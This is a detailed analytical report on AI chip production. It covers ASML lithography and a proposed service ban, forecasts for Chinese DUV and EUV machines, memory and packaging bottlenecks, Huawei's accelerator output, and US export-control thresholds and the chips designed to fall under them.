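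A gradual decline seems more likely than a sudden stop. Machines would spend more time waiting for parts, and some would lose accuracy. The lost accuracy would hurt SMIC badly because multipatterning leaves little room for misalignment. According to ChinaTalk, there is no obvious Chinese replacement for lithography machines that fail, whereas Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines are at or near the required level.

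The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules. His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington on 9 December to argue against it. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should decide on export restrictions together. ASML declined to comment to Reuters on the scaled-back bill.

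This kind of pressure has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. Western European governments told their companies to continue, and the United States dropped the order a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is weak because European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the sales of particular companies. The United States has also been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years. Even so, a service ban would be much easier to enforce with Dutch help, because most of ASML's staff, records and spare parts are outside the United States.

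A different objection, from an anonymous lithography engineer, is that China would learn to build its own machines if ASML abandoned the ones there, because the people left to keep them running would have to work out how every part functions. A 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, provides some evidence for this. The seven experts surveyed on what China lacked for making chip equipment rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined. A ban would also send customers to Chinese parts makers and give fabs a reason to try domestic machines that they have so far avoided.

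However, China is already learning from ASML's machines. It can take apart the DUV machines it has imported, and Reuters found a team of about 100 recent graduates reverse-engineering components for the country's EUV project. The Chinese engineers who maintain ASML's machines would bring their knowledge with them, but they could already do that by changing jobs. Maintenance also teaches some skills better than others. An engineer who replaces a laser may learn enough to help a Chinese company copy it, but wouldn't learn how to polish a lens by fitting one. A fab whose scanners keep breaking down also has fewer good wafers for testing Chinese equipment.

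A service ban would probably help Chinese parts makers quite a lot but do less to speed up China's development of complete machines. China would lose chip output almost immediately. The ban therefore looks better for a government that wants to hold China back for the next few years than for one that wants ASML to remain the only supplier for as long as possible.

### How long before China builds its own

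The AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese lithography machines would enter large-scale commercial use by comparing China's progress with ASML's. It chose that milestone because a machine that produces a few working chips in a laboratory can still be many years from commercial use. It made separate forecasts for immersion DUV machines capable of making 7 nm chips and EUV machines capable of making 5 nm chips, using two methods for each.

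The industry-level method measures how long the global industry took to develop a technology and adds that to the year China started. Thirty years passed between Nikon's first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's commercial 7 nm production in 2018. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, began in 2002, so adding 30 years gives 2032 for the same milestone. The gap is 27 years if counted from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991. SMEE sold a comparable machine in 2011, so adding 27 years gives 2038.

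EUV took 23 years to go from the formation of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's use of it for 5 nm chips in 2020. China made EUV a national goal in 2015 but only began serious commercial development around 2021. If China also took 23 years, it would reach the same stage in 2038 counting from 2015, or in 2044 counting from 2021.

The product-level method is to match China's best current machine to an older ASML machine and count the years ASML took to advance from there. The forecast treats a 2025 DUV prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, as similar to what ASML had in 2007. ASML launched the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di eight years later, and TSMC started 7 nm production three years after that. The forecast compares China's 2025 EUV prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production.

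| Chinese machine in large-scale use | Industry-level method | Product-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The midpoints are around 2035 for DUV, and 2038 and 2041 for EUV. For EUV, the AI Futures Project suggests starting from the late 2030s and adjusting for any differences between China's position and ASML's.

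The industry-level method may overestimate the wait, because it includes years when nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips. Chinese companies don't have to wait for that demand to appear. On the other hand, ASML grew out of work at the Dutch electronics company Philips and had experienced suppliers, while SMEE started with much less. All the estimates are based on the history of one successful company, so the uncertainty is wider than the ranges in the table.

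#### Five machines, then twenty

News from China in July 2026 suggested faster progress. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that combined teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, had reportedly started making immersion DUV machines in small numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with roughly 130 from ASML in a typical year. The first machines were due to go to SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing.

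Those plans fit the AI Futures Project's forecast fairly well. It had already assumed that a Chinese machine available in 2027 would resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2009. ASML took six years to get from that machine to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC reached 7 nm production three years later. At the same pace, China would have a machine like the NXT:1980Di in 2033 and reach 7 nm production with such machines in 2036, which matches the range given earlier. If the machines from 2026 are already as good as the NXT:1950i, both dates would be a year earlier.

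But China could benefit long before it matched ASML's volume. Suppose 20 Chinese machines each exposed 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of the speed of ASML's best, and ran half the time. With 60 exposures per wafer, they could process about 146,000 wafers a year, enough for roughly three million accelerators at 21 per wafer. This assumes that the machines could align the layers well enough to get that yield, and nobody outside the project knows whether they could. Aishengna hasn't published alignment or speed figures, and no one has shown its machine in public.

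The machines also contain many critical parts from Japan. Late deliveries from Japanese suppliers limited the 2026 plan to about five machines, and an export ban on the parts could stop production. Aishengna may therefore be able to assemble a useful machine well before China can do without foreign suppliers.

#### An EUV prototype that doesn't yet make chips

China's EUV project is much further behind. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but hadn't made working chips. The prototype used parts from old ASML machines and second-hand components bought through intermediaries. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

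These dates are consistent with a forecast of the late 2030s, because making the first working chips is much easier than running a commercial fab. ASML had its first full EUV prototype in 2010, but its customers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. A similar delay after 2030 would put large-scale Chinese production around 2039.

One of the problems still to solve is the power of the light, which affects how quickly a machine can expose each wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that a Chinese source at the Harbin Institute of Technology produces about 100 watts, compared with 600 for ASML's production sources. Another team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light and needs about 5.5% for a commercial machine. More power alone wouldn't be enough, since the mirrors, masks and moving stages also have to work together for thousands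 of hours.

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction could easily be right without having much effect on chip production, because machines can stay pre-commercial for years. ASML had EUV machines that might be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. His DUV prediction is harder to reconcile with Aishengna's dependence on Japanese parts. Even if China makes all the parts itself by then, the machines might be too slow or inaccurate to produce 7 nm chips at scale.

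### What could bring the dates forward

China already knows that EUV lithography can work and roughly how, a clear advantage that ASML lacked when it was developing the technology. ASML spent time on xenon as a source of EUV light before it settled on tin. Chinese engineers can start with tin and read decades of published research on it. That helps them avoid some expensive mistakes, although making a good tin source is still difficult.

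Chinese companies can also hire people who have built these machines. Reuters' sources said building the EUV prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Hackers linked to China have broken into ASML's systems more than once, and a former ASML employee took trade secrets to China. Stolen designs would help, but many of the skills needed to assemble and adjust a machine come from practice.

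Money constrains China less than it did ASML. China's main state chip fund plans to invest about $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography as one of its targets, so Chinese suppliers can develop a part without first proving it will be profitable. Demand is also larger. ASML sold its early EUV machines by the tens, mostly to make phone chips, while the AI Futures Project thinks Chinese fabs might want more than 100 a year for AI.

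AI could speed up the engineering. EUV machines contain millions of lines of code, and coding agents could write and test some of it. AI could also improve the simulations that engineers use before building a part, choose more useful experiments, or run them in an automated laboratory. But someone still has to make the mirrors and expose real wafers. If a third of a 12-year programme were software and analysis, and AI made that third five times faster, the programme would still take almost nine years. To shorten it much further, AI would have to speed up the physical experiments too. ASML can also use the same tools to keep improving its machines.

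Getting Chinese fabs to use domestic lithography machines may be as hard as designing them. ASML developed EUV alongside TSMC, whose engineers ran wafers through early machines and reported what went wrong. Chinese fabs have mostly refused to test domestic machines this way because ASML's machines have higher output and better yields. SMEE completed a prototype of a 90 nm-class DUV machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any.

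Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has tried to change that by requiring fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers. Domestic companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025 but only 18% of the lithography equipment, and most of that was for older chips and packaging. The rule should help Aishengna find customers, although fabs could also meet it by buying Chinese etching and deposition machines and still buying lithography machines from ASML.

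Shortages of other supplies could cause further delays. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist the country uses for two older kinds of DUV lithography, and they have barely begun research on resists for EUV. Japan could therefore still delay production at a fab full of Chinese EUV machines by withholding these chemicals. For this reason, the AI Futures Project recommends giving more weight to whether SMIC uses domestic machines on its production lines than to announcements of new prototypes.

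### Other ways to print fine patterns

China might avoid some of ASML's problems by making EUV light with a particle accelerator. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to use a method called steady-state microbunching, which sends electrons around a ring in tightly packed groups. If the groups are short enough, the light from all the electrons adds up and the beam becomes much brighter. The ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, and the project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

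The American company xLight is working on a different accelerator source, a free-electron laser that would feed light to ASML's scanners through pipes. If it succeeds, it will improve ASML's machines and leave customers just as dependent on ASML. Tsinghua's source would help China more, but it would replace only one part of an EUV machine. Chinese companies would still need the rest of ASML's supply chain, including mirrors, masks, stages and resist.

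X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and could in principle print finer lines. Researchers explored X-ray lithography in the 1990s, but the industry chose EUV. Substrate, another American company, is now trying to build X-ray machines that would compete with ASML's. The AI Futures Project considers its plans more speculative than xLight's. If Substrate succeeds, the United States would have a lithography supplier under its own jurisdiction and could more easily deny machines to China without Dutch agreement. But a worldwide limit on chip production would then require monitoring a second company.

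Nanoimprint lithography forms the pattern with a mould instead of light. A machine presses the patterned mould into liquid resist, hardens the resist and lifts the mould away. The smallest feature therefore depends on the mould, and the resolution formula doesn't apply. Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine for advanced chips since 2023. Because the mould touches every wafer, a speck of dust can spoil the pattern or damage the mould, and a damaged mould may repeat the flaw on the next wafer. Engineers also have to align the mould with the layers underneath as accurately as they would an optical mask.

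Nanoimprint suits memory chips better than large processors, because memory chips have repeating patterns and spare cells that can replace faulty ones. The method seems unlikely to replace EUV for AI accelerators soon, but China could use it for some layers if the defect rate fell. A ban that named only EUV and immersion DUV machines wouldn't cover nanoimprint.

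## Memory, packaging and other bottlenecks

Even with enough lithography machines, accelerator production also depends on memory and packaging, and the scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be made.

### From wafers to finished accelerators

Nvidia's B300, its main accelerator of late 2025, has two processor dies close to the largest size a scanner can print. It also has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold 288 GB in total. Suppose the industry had put all its capacity into B300s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI publishes formulas and most of the inputs for working out how many it could have made in a month:

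1. About 60 of these dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts yields on advanced processes at 50% to 85%, with large dies at the low end. At 60%, a wafer gives 36 good dies, enough for 18 accelerators. TSMC was finishing about 192,000 wafers a month on the family of processes that the B300 uses.
2. TSMC could package about 66,000 wafers a month. Judging by the area of the dies and memory stacks, about 16 B300s fit on each packaging wafer.
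3. Memory makers were selling about $3.7 billion of HBM a month. At an assumed $15 per GB, the memory for one B300 costs $4,320.

Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that TSMC's packaging yield is now above 98%, so the table below assumes that 2% of packages fail. It shows how many accelerators each input would have allowed, in millions a month.

| Change | Processor wafers | Packaging | Memory | Output |
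|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Half the processor wafers | 1.7 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Half the packaging | 3.4 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Half the memory | 3.4 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Halving the supply of processor wafers would not have reduced output, provided Nvidia could outbid phone and PC makers for what remained. Making 850,000 B300s takes only about 48,000 wafers. Halving the packaging supply would have cut output by 39%, and halving the memory supply by 50%.

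The memory figure is the least certain. At $12 per GB, there would have been enough memory for 1.06 million accelerators, slightly more than TSMC could package. But Epoch AI's estimates of actual use also suggest that memory was scarcest. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 97% of the world's HBM and 84% of TSMC's advanced packaging. Over the whole year, they used only about 10% of advanced processor wafers.

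A year earlier, packaging was the scarcest input. The same four companies used 98% of it in the last quarter of 2024, but only about two thirds of the HBM. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines while newer chips needed much more memory. A limit designed around one bottleneck can therefore lose much of its effect within a few months.

Chip designers can also put less memory in each accelerator. If Nvidia had halved the B300's memory to 144 GB, half the HBM would still have been enough for 850,000 of them. Early reports gave Nvidia's Rubin Ultra accelerator 1 TB of memory, but according to more recent reports described by Epoch AI, Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 GB.

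### Why AI chips need so much memory

HBM is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies. The manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals between layers. It grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts out the dies and bonds them into a stack. The packaging company places the stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of short wires that carry far more data than the connections on a normal circuit board.

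As with stacked processor dies, one bad layer can ruin the rest. If each layer of a 12-die stack has a 97% chance of working, the whole stack works 69% of the time. At 90% per layer, that falls to 28%.

Accelerators need this kind of memory because they can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers, a problem engineers call the memory wall. A language model with 70 billion weights (its adjustable internal numbers), each stored in 4 bits, takes up 35 GB. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all 35 GB, which takes 4.4 milliseconds at the B300's 8 TB a second. The arithmetic takes about 0.01 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

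Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a formula called the roofline model to describe this:

operations per second = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak speed, B is the number of bytes it can read per second, and I is the number of operations it does on each byte. A B300 needs to do about 1,700 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Generating text for one user takes about 4 operations per byte, since each byte holds two weights and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition.

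Serving many users together helps, because the chip can use each weight for all of them after reading it once. With about 420 users, reading the weights would no longer limit the chip's speed. But the chip also keeps a separate record of each conversation, which it has to reread for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that with Meta's Llama 3 70B, the record of a 128,000-token conversation would take up 43 GB. The model's weights take up 140 GB in the same number format.

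Processing a user's prompt depends less on memory speed, because the chip can work on all the tokens at once and reuse each weight many times. Huawei takes advantage of this by selling a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, the 950PR, for processing prompts. The 950PR reads 1.6 TB a second, compared with 4 TB a second for the 950DT, which has the same processor dies. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to the cheaper memory found in phones.

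### The shortage and the US ban

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to market research cited in Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026). Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that all three were effectively sold out as of May. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and the International Energy Agency expects much the same. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV lithography machines. Restricting lithography machines could therefore reduce the supply of memory as well as processors.

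The United States restricted sales of some advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already been stockpiling it. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, including around 7 million from Samsung in December. That was enough for one to two million Huawei accelerators, which made the restrictions much less effective in their first year.

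The ban still changed who got high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The share bought by companies other than the four big US designers fell from about 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI attributes much of the drop to China. The ban helped deny chips to a rival, but it left more memory for Nvidia and its US competitors and did nothing to slow AI development worldwide.

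Chinese companies now look for HBM through unofficial channels. Popa reports that it can cost several times the normal price there. In September 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

### How far CXMT has come

CXMT is China's largest memory maker and the world's fourth-largest DRAM company. As of late October 2026, it planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type used in the B300, within two months. Popa, relaying Reuters, puts CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

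The company is using a growing share of its factory capacity for HBM. Epoch AI uses estimates of 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These figures overstate usable output because yields are poor. At a yield of 25%, 30,000 wafers produce about as much usable memory as 11,000 would at 70%.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 assumes that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. That figure now looks too high. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei was still shipping accelerators with HBM, but hadn't said where the memory came from.

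### Packaging and leading-edge fabs

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is called CoWoS. The company could process about 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) forecasts 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, although Epoch AI used a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000 for 2026.

Even this growth hasn't met demand. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described packaging capacity as "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Capacity was still short in September. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC is developing one with 14 times the area of the largest single die, and only about three would fit on a wafer.

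Packaging is the easiest of the main bottlenecks to relieve. Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Customers can also turn to other companies, such as Intel and Amkor. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, argued on the company's July earnings call that competing packagers would help TSMC sell more processor wafers, according to Statementdog's Chinese-language summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

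China has several large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, and can still import many of the machines it needs. Withholding packaging would therefore slow China less than withholding memory.

Leading-edge fabs take longer to build. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, mostly on advanced processes. It has announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building for its second fab and is installing equipment, but doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

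Wei said in October that demand was still far above supply and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would grow or shrink. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and ordinary server processors, made up 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, and smartphones 21%.

Fab capacity was less of a bottleneck than memory in 2025 because AI companies could outbid other customers for wafers. That will get harder as AI takes a larger share of wafers. Nvidia's Rubin is also moving to a 3 nm process, where it competes for capacity with phone chips and with accelerators from Google and Amazon. Fab capacity could become the scarcest input within a few years, particularly if memory makers expand faster than TSMC.

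### What limits Huawei

Huawei is the best test of whether memory now holds China back more than lithography does. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, in four groups:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
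| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The split is uncertain, especially the smuggled part, which Epoch AI inferred from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 two-die accelerators. But the total of 1.5 million matches a later Wall Street Journal report.

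If the estimates are roughly right, SMIC has plenty of spare wafer capacity. Epoch AI's figures include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. At a 30% yield, which gives 43 good dies per wafer as calculated earlier, making them takes about 4,100 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and denser chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even at a 10% yield, the dies would take only about a fifth of that capacity. SMIC also has to make phone chips and other companies' accelerators, but it could probably make many more Ascend dies if Huawei had enough memory for them.

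Huawei didn't have to rely on SMIC alone before 2026. It had gotten around export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

More memory would help Huawei, but its chips would still be weak. With unlimited HBM, 20,000 SMIC wafers a month (a third of the total) and the same 30% yield, Huawei could make about 5.2 million Ascend 950s a year. Each has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal about 2.6 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million. Unlimited memory would therefore raise Huawei's output from just under 4% of Nvidia's to about 11%.

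So memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can make, and lithography limits how much each one can do. Epoch AI separates the two effects by considering what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. In that scenario, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026. It also has a smaller lead in computing power per gigabyte, as described earlier, so its total computing power is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 to one, close to the ninefold gap in computing power per gigabyte, and Nvidia still has about 100 times as much total computing power.

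Memory is clearly the tighter limit in 2026, though not an absolute one, since half of Huawei's accelerators probably contain no HBM. By 2028 the two limits would be about equally important. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Materials

Besides photoresist and silicon wafers, Japan supplies nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks, through Hoya and AGC. It is also the main source of T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that keeps chip packages from warping. Nvidia has reserved supplies of T-glass, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

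Japan has used this position before, in 2019, when it began requiring individual licences to export photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean fabs kept running, partly because Japan still approved some shipments and partly because the companies found other suppliers. A complete ban would have been much harder to cope with.

China's leverage comes from gallium, germanium and rare earths. Gallium and germanium matter more for power electronics and optical links than for processor dies. Rare earths go into the magnets in many kinds of machines, including chipmaking tools. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In 2024, it banned sales of both metals to the United States the day after the US government announced its HBM controls.

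Rare earths have given China more bargaining power. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some carmakers had to stop production lines because they couldn't get magnets. That July the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip design software to China, as part of a deal in which China eased its controls on rare-earth exports. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year after reaching a truce with the United States. It suspended the gallium and germanium ban at the same time.

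None of this seems to have noticeably reduced the supply of AI accelerators. Chipmakers use small amounts of these metals and can stockpile them or buy them through other countries. China got results by threatening other industries, and it could do so again in response to new chip controls.

### Ranking the bottlenecks

The table ranks these inputs by how well restricting them would limit AI without harming other industries. The times are rough estimates.

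| Input | Main suppliers | Time to build a substitute | Damage to other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies | Two to four years for China | Low: AI uses about 90% |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | One to two years | Low: AI uses over 80% |
| Leading-edge fabs | Mainly TSMC | Two to three years for TSMC to add a fab; probably over a decade for China | High: phones, PCs and servers |
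| Japanese materials | A few companies for each | Several years for advanced photoresist | Very high: almost all chips |
| Chinese metals | Mainly China | A few years for new refineries | Very high: cars, electronics and defence |

Memory ranks first because it has few suppliers and few uses outside AI, and because China can't yet replace it. Leading-edge fabs would rank higher if time were the only criterion.

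Packaging is almost as good a target as memory for slowing AI everywhere, because China's share of advanced accelerators is so small. A general cap on leading-edge wafers would work badly because AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers. Phones would probably run short long before accelerators did.

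## Limits on chip designs and design software

A government can also set limits on what an accelerator can do, whichever factory makes it. The United States has restricted chip exports by arithmetic speed since 2022, and it restricts some of the software and know-how for designing chips. How much these limits can achieve depends partly on how much of an accelerator's performance comes from its design.

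### What design adds to lithography

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down the gains of the previous decade. By his count, a single Nvidia chip had become about 1,000 times faster at running AI models:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 |
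| Skipping zeros in the model | 2 |

The largest gain came from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. Shorter numbers also take up less memory.

The gain from better instructions came mainly from matrix units. In Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 20 times as much energy as the single 16-bit multiplication and addition it triggers. A matrix unit does a block of multiplications per instruction, which cuts that overhead to about 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic. Skipping zeros helps only if developers first set half of a model's weights to zero, and many don't.

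Dally's factor of 2.5 understates what manufacturing contributed. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, 11 times as many as Nvidia's best chip of 2012, and Nvidia couldn't have fitted the extra arithmetic units without them. According to Nvidia's specifications, 16-bit speed rose 3.2-fold from the A100 to the H100, through improvements in both design and manufacturing. The H100 has 1.22 times as many processor cores, runs them 1.3 times as fast, and does twice as much matrix arithmetic per core in each cycle. Doubling the arithmetic per core was a design choice, but Nvidia needed a denser process to fit the extra circuits, and the chip's power rose from 400 to 700 watts.

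Memory can improve without any change to the processor. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster. Faster links between chips also help, because they let a developer split a large model across many accelerators without leaving them waiting for each other's data.

A country with older lithography can copy most of these ideas, but they won't close the gap by themselves because Nvidia uses them too. The biggest of them, using lower-precision numbers, is also nearly used up. Nvidia's B300 already does much of its work in 4-bit numbers, so the number of bits can be halved at most twice more.

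### How US rules define a restricted chip

The US Commerce Department's export-control office set out the current measures in October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. A manufacturer calculates TPP for every number format the chip supports and reports the highest value, without counting any gain from skipping zeros.

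Performance density is TPP divided by the area in mm² of the chip's advanced processor dies.

An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its die covers 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with much of it switched off. It does 296 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

| Group | A chip falls into it if |
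|---|---|
| Strictest controls | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| Lighter controls | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density 3.2 to 5.92 |

For chips in the lighter group, the seller could notify the government before exporting and go ahead if it didn't object. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* also describes an exemption for consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800.

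The density measure forces sellers to spread a chip's arithmetic over a large area of silicon. Without it, a company could sell four small chips of 4,000 TPP each in place of one large one. To stay below a density of 3.2, a chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 mm² of advanced silicon. The H100 has almost seven times the TPP on a die only 10% larger than that.

### Chips made to fit the rules

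The first version of the rules, from October 2022, restricted a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and a link speed to other chips of 600 GB a second. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB a second and sold the result in China as the A800, then did the same with the H100 to make the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory speed (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
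|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |

The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell just below the limits for the lighter group. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB a second.

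### Why the limits missed memory

A chip generating text for a few users spends most of its time waiting for data (see the section on memory). The H20 reads its memory 19% faster than the H100, so it is better for that kind of work despite having 15% of the H100's TPP.

The roofline formula shows where the H20's advantage ends. The H20 reaches its top speed of 296 trillion operations a second at 74 operations per byte. The H100, with memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second, needs 88 operations per byte to match that speed. With 8-bit weights, each user adds two operations per byte, so the H20 is faster until the chip is serving about 44 users at once. Beyond that the H100 is faster, and for training or processing long prompts it is up to 6.7 times as fast.

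The US government acted on this in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip with similar memory or link speeds, needed a licence for export to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chip sales to China, would originally have set numerical limits on these speeds. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the version introduced in the House kept the existing TPP and density limits and also covered any chip that reached 1,400 GB a second in memory speed, 1,100 in link speed, or 1,700 in the two combined. The H20's memory speed is nearly three times the memory limit.

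### From the H20 to the H200

The government reversed its H20 decision within months. In July 2025 it told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China, with the government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had refused such exports by default, but would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

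These limits are well above the H200's specifications. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, falls just within them. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, far above the limit.

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions the exporter must also meet: proof that US customers have enough supply, checks on the buyer, and tests by an independent American laboratory. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must name any remote users in China and several other countries.

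The H200 decision seems to have mattered less than either side expected. Lawfare wrote that China both approved and throttled imports of the chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

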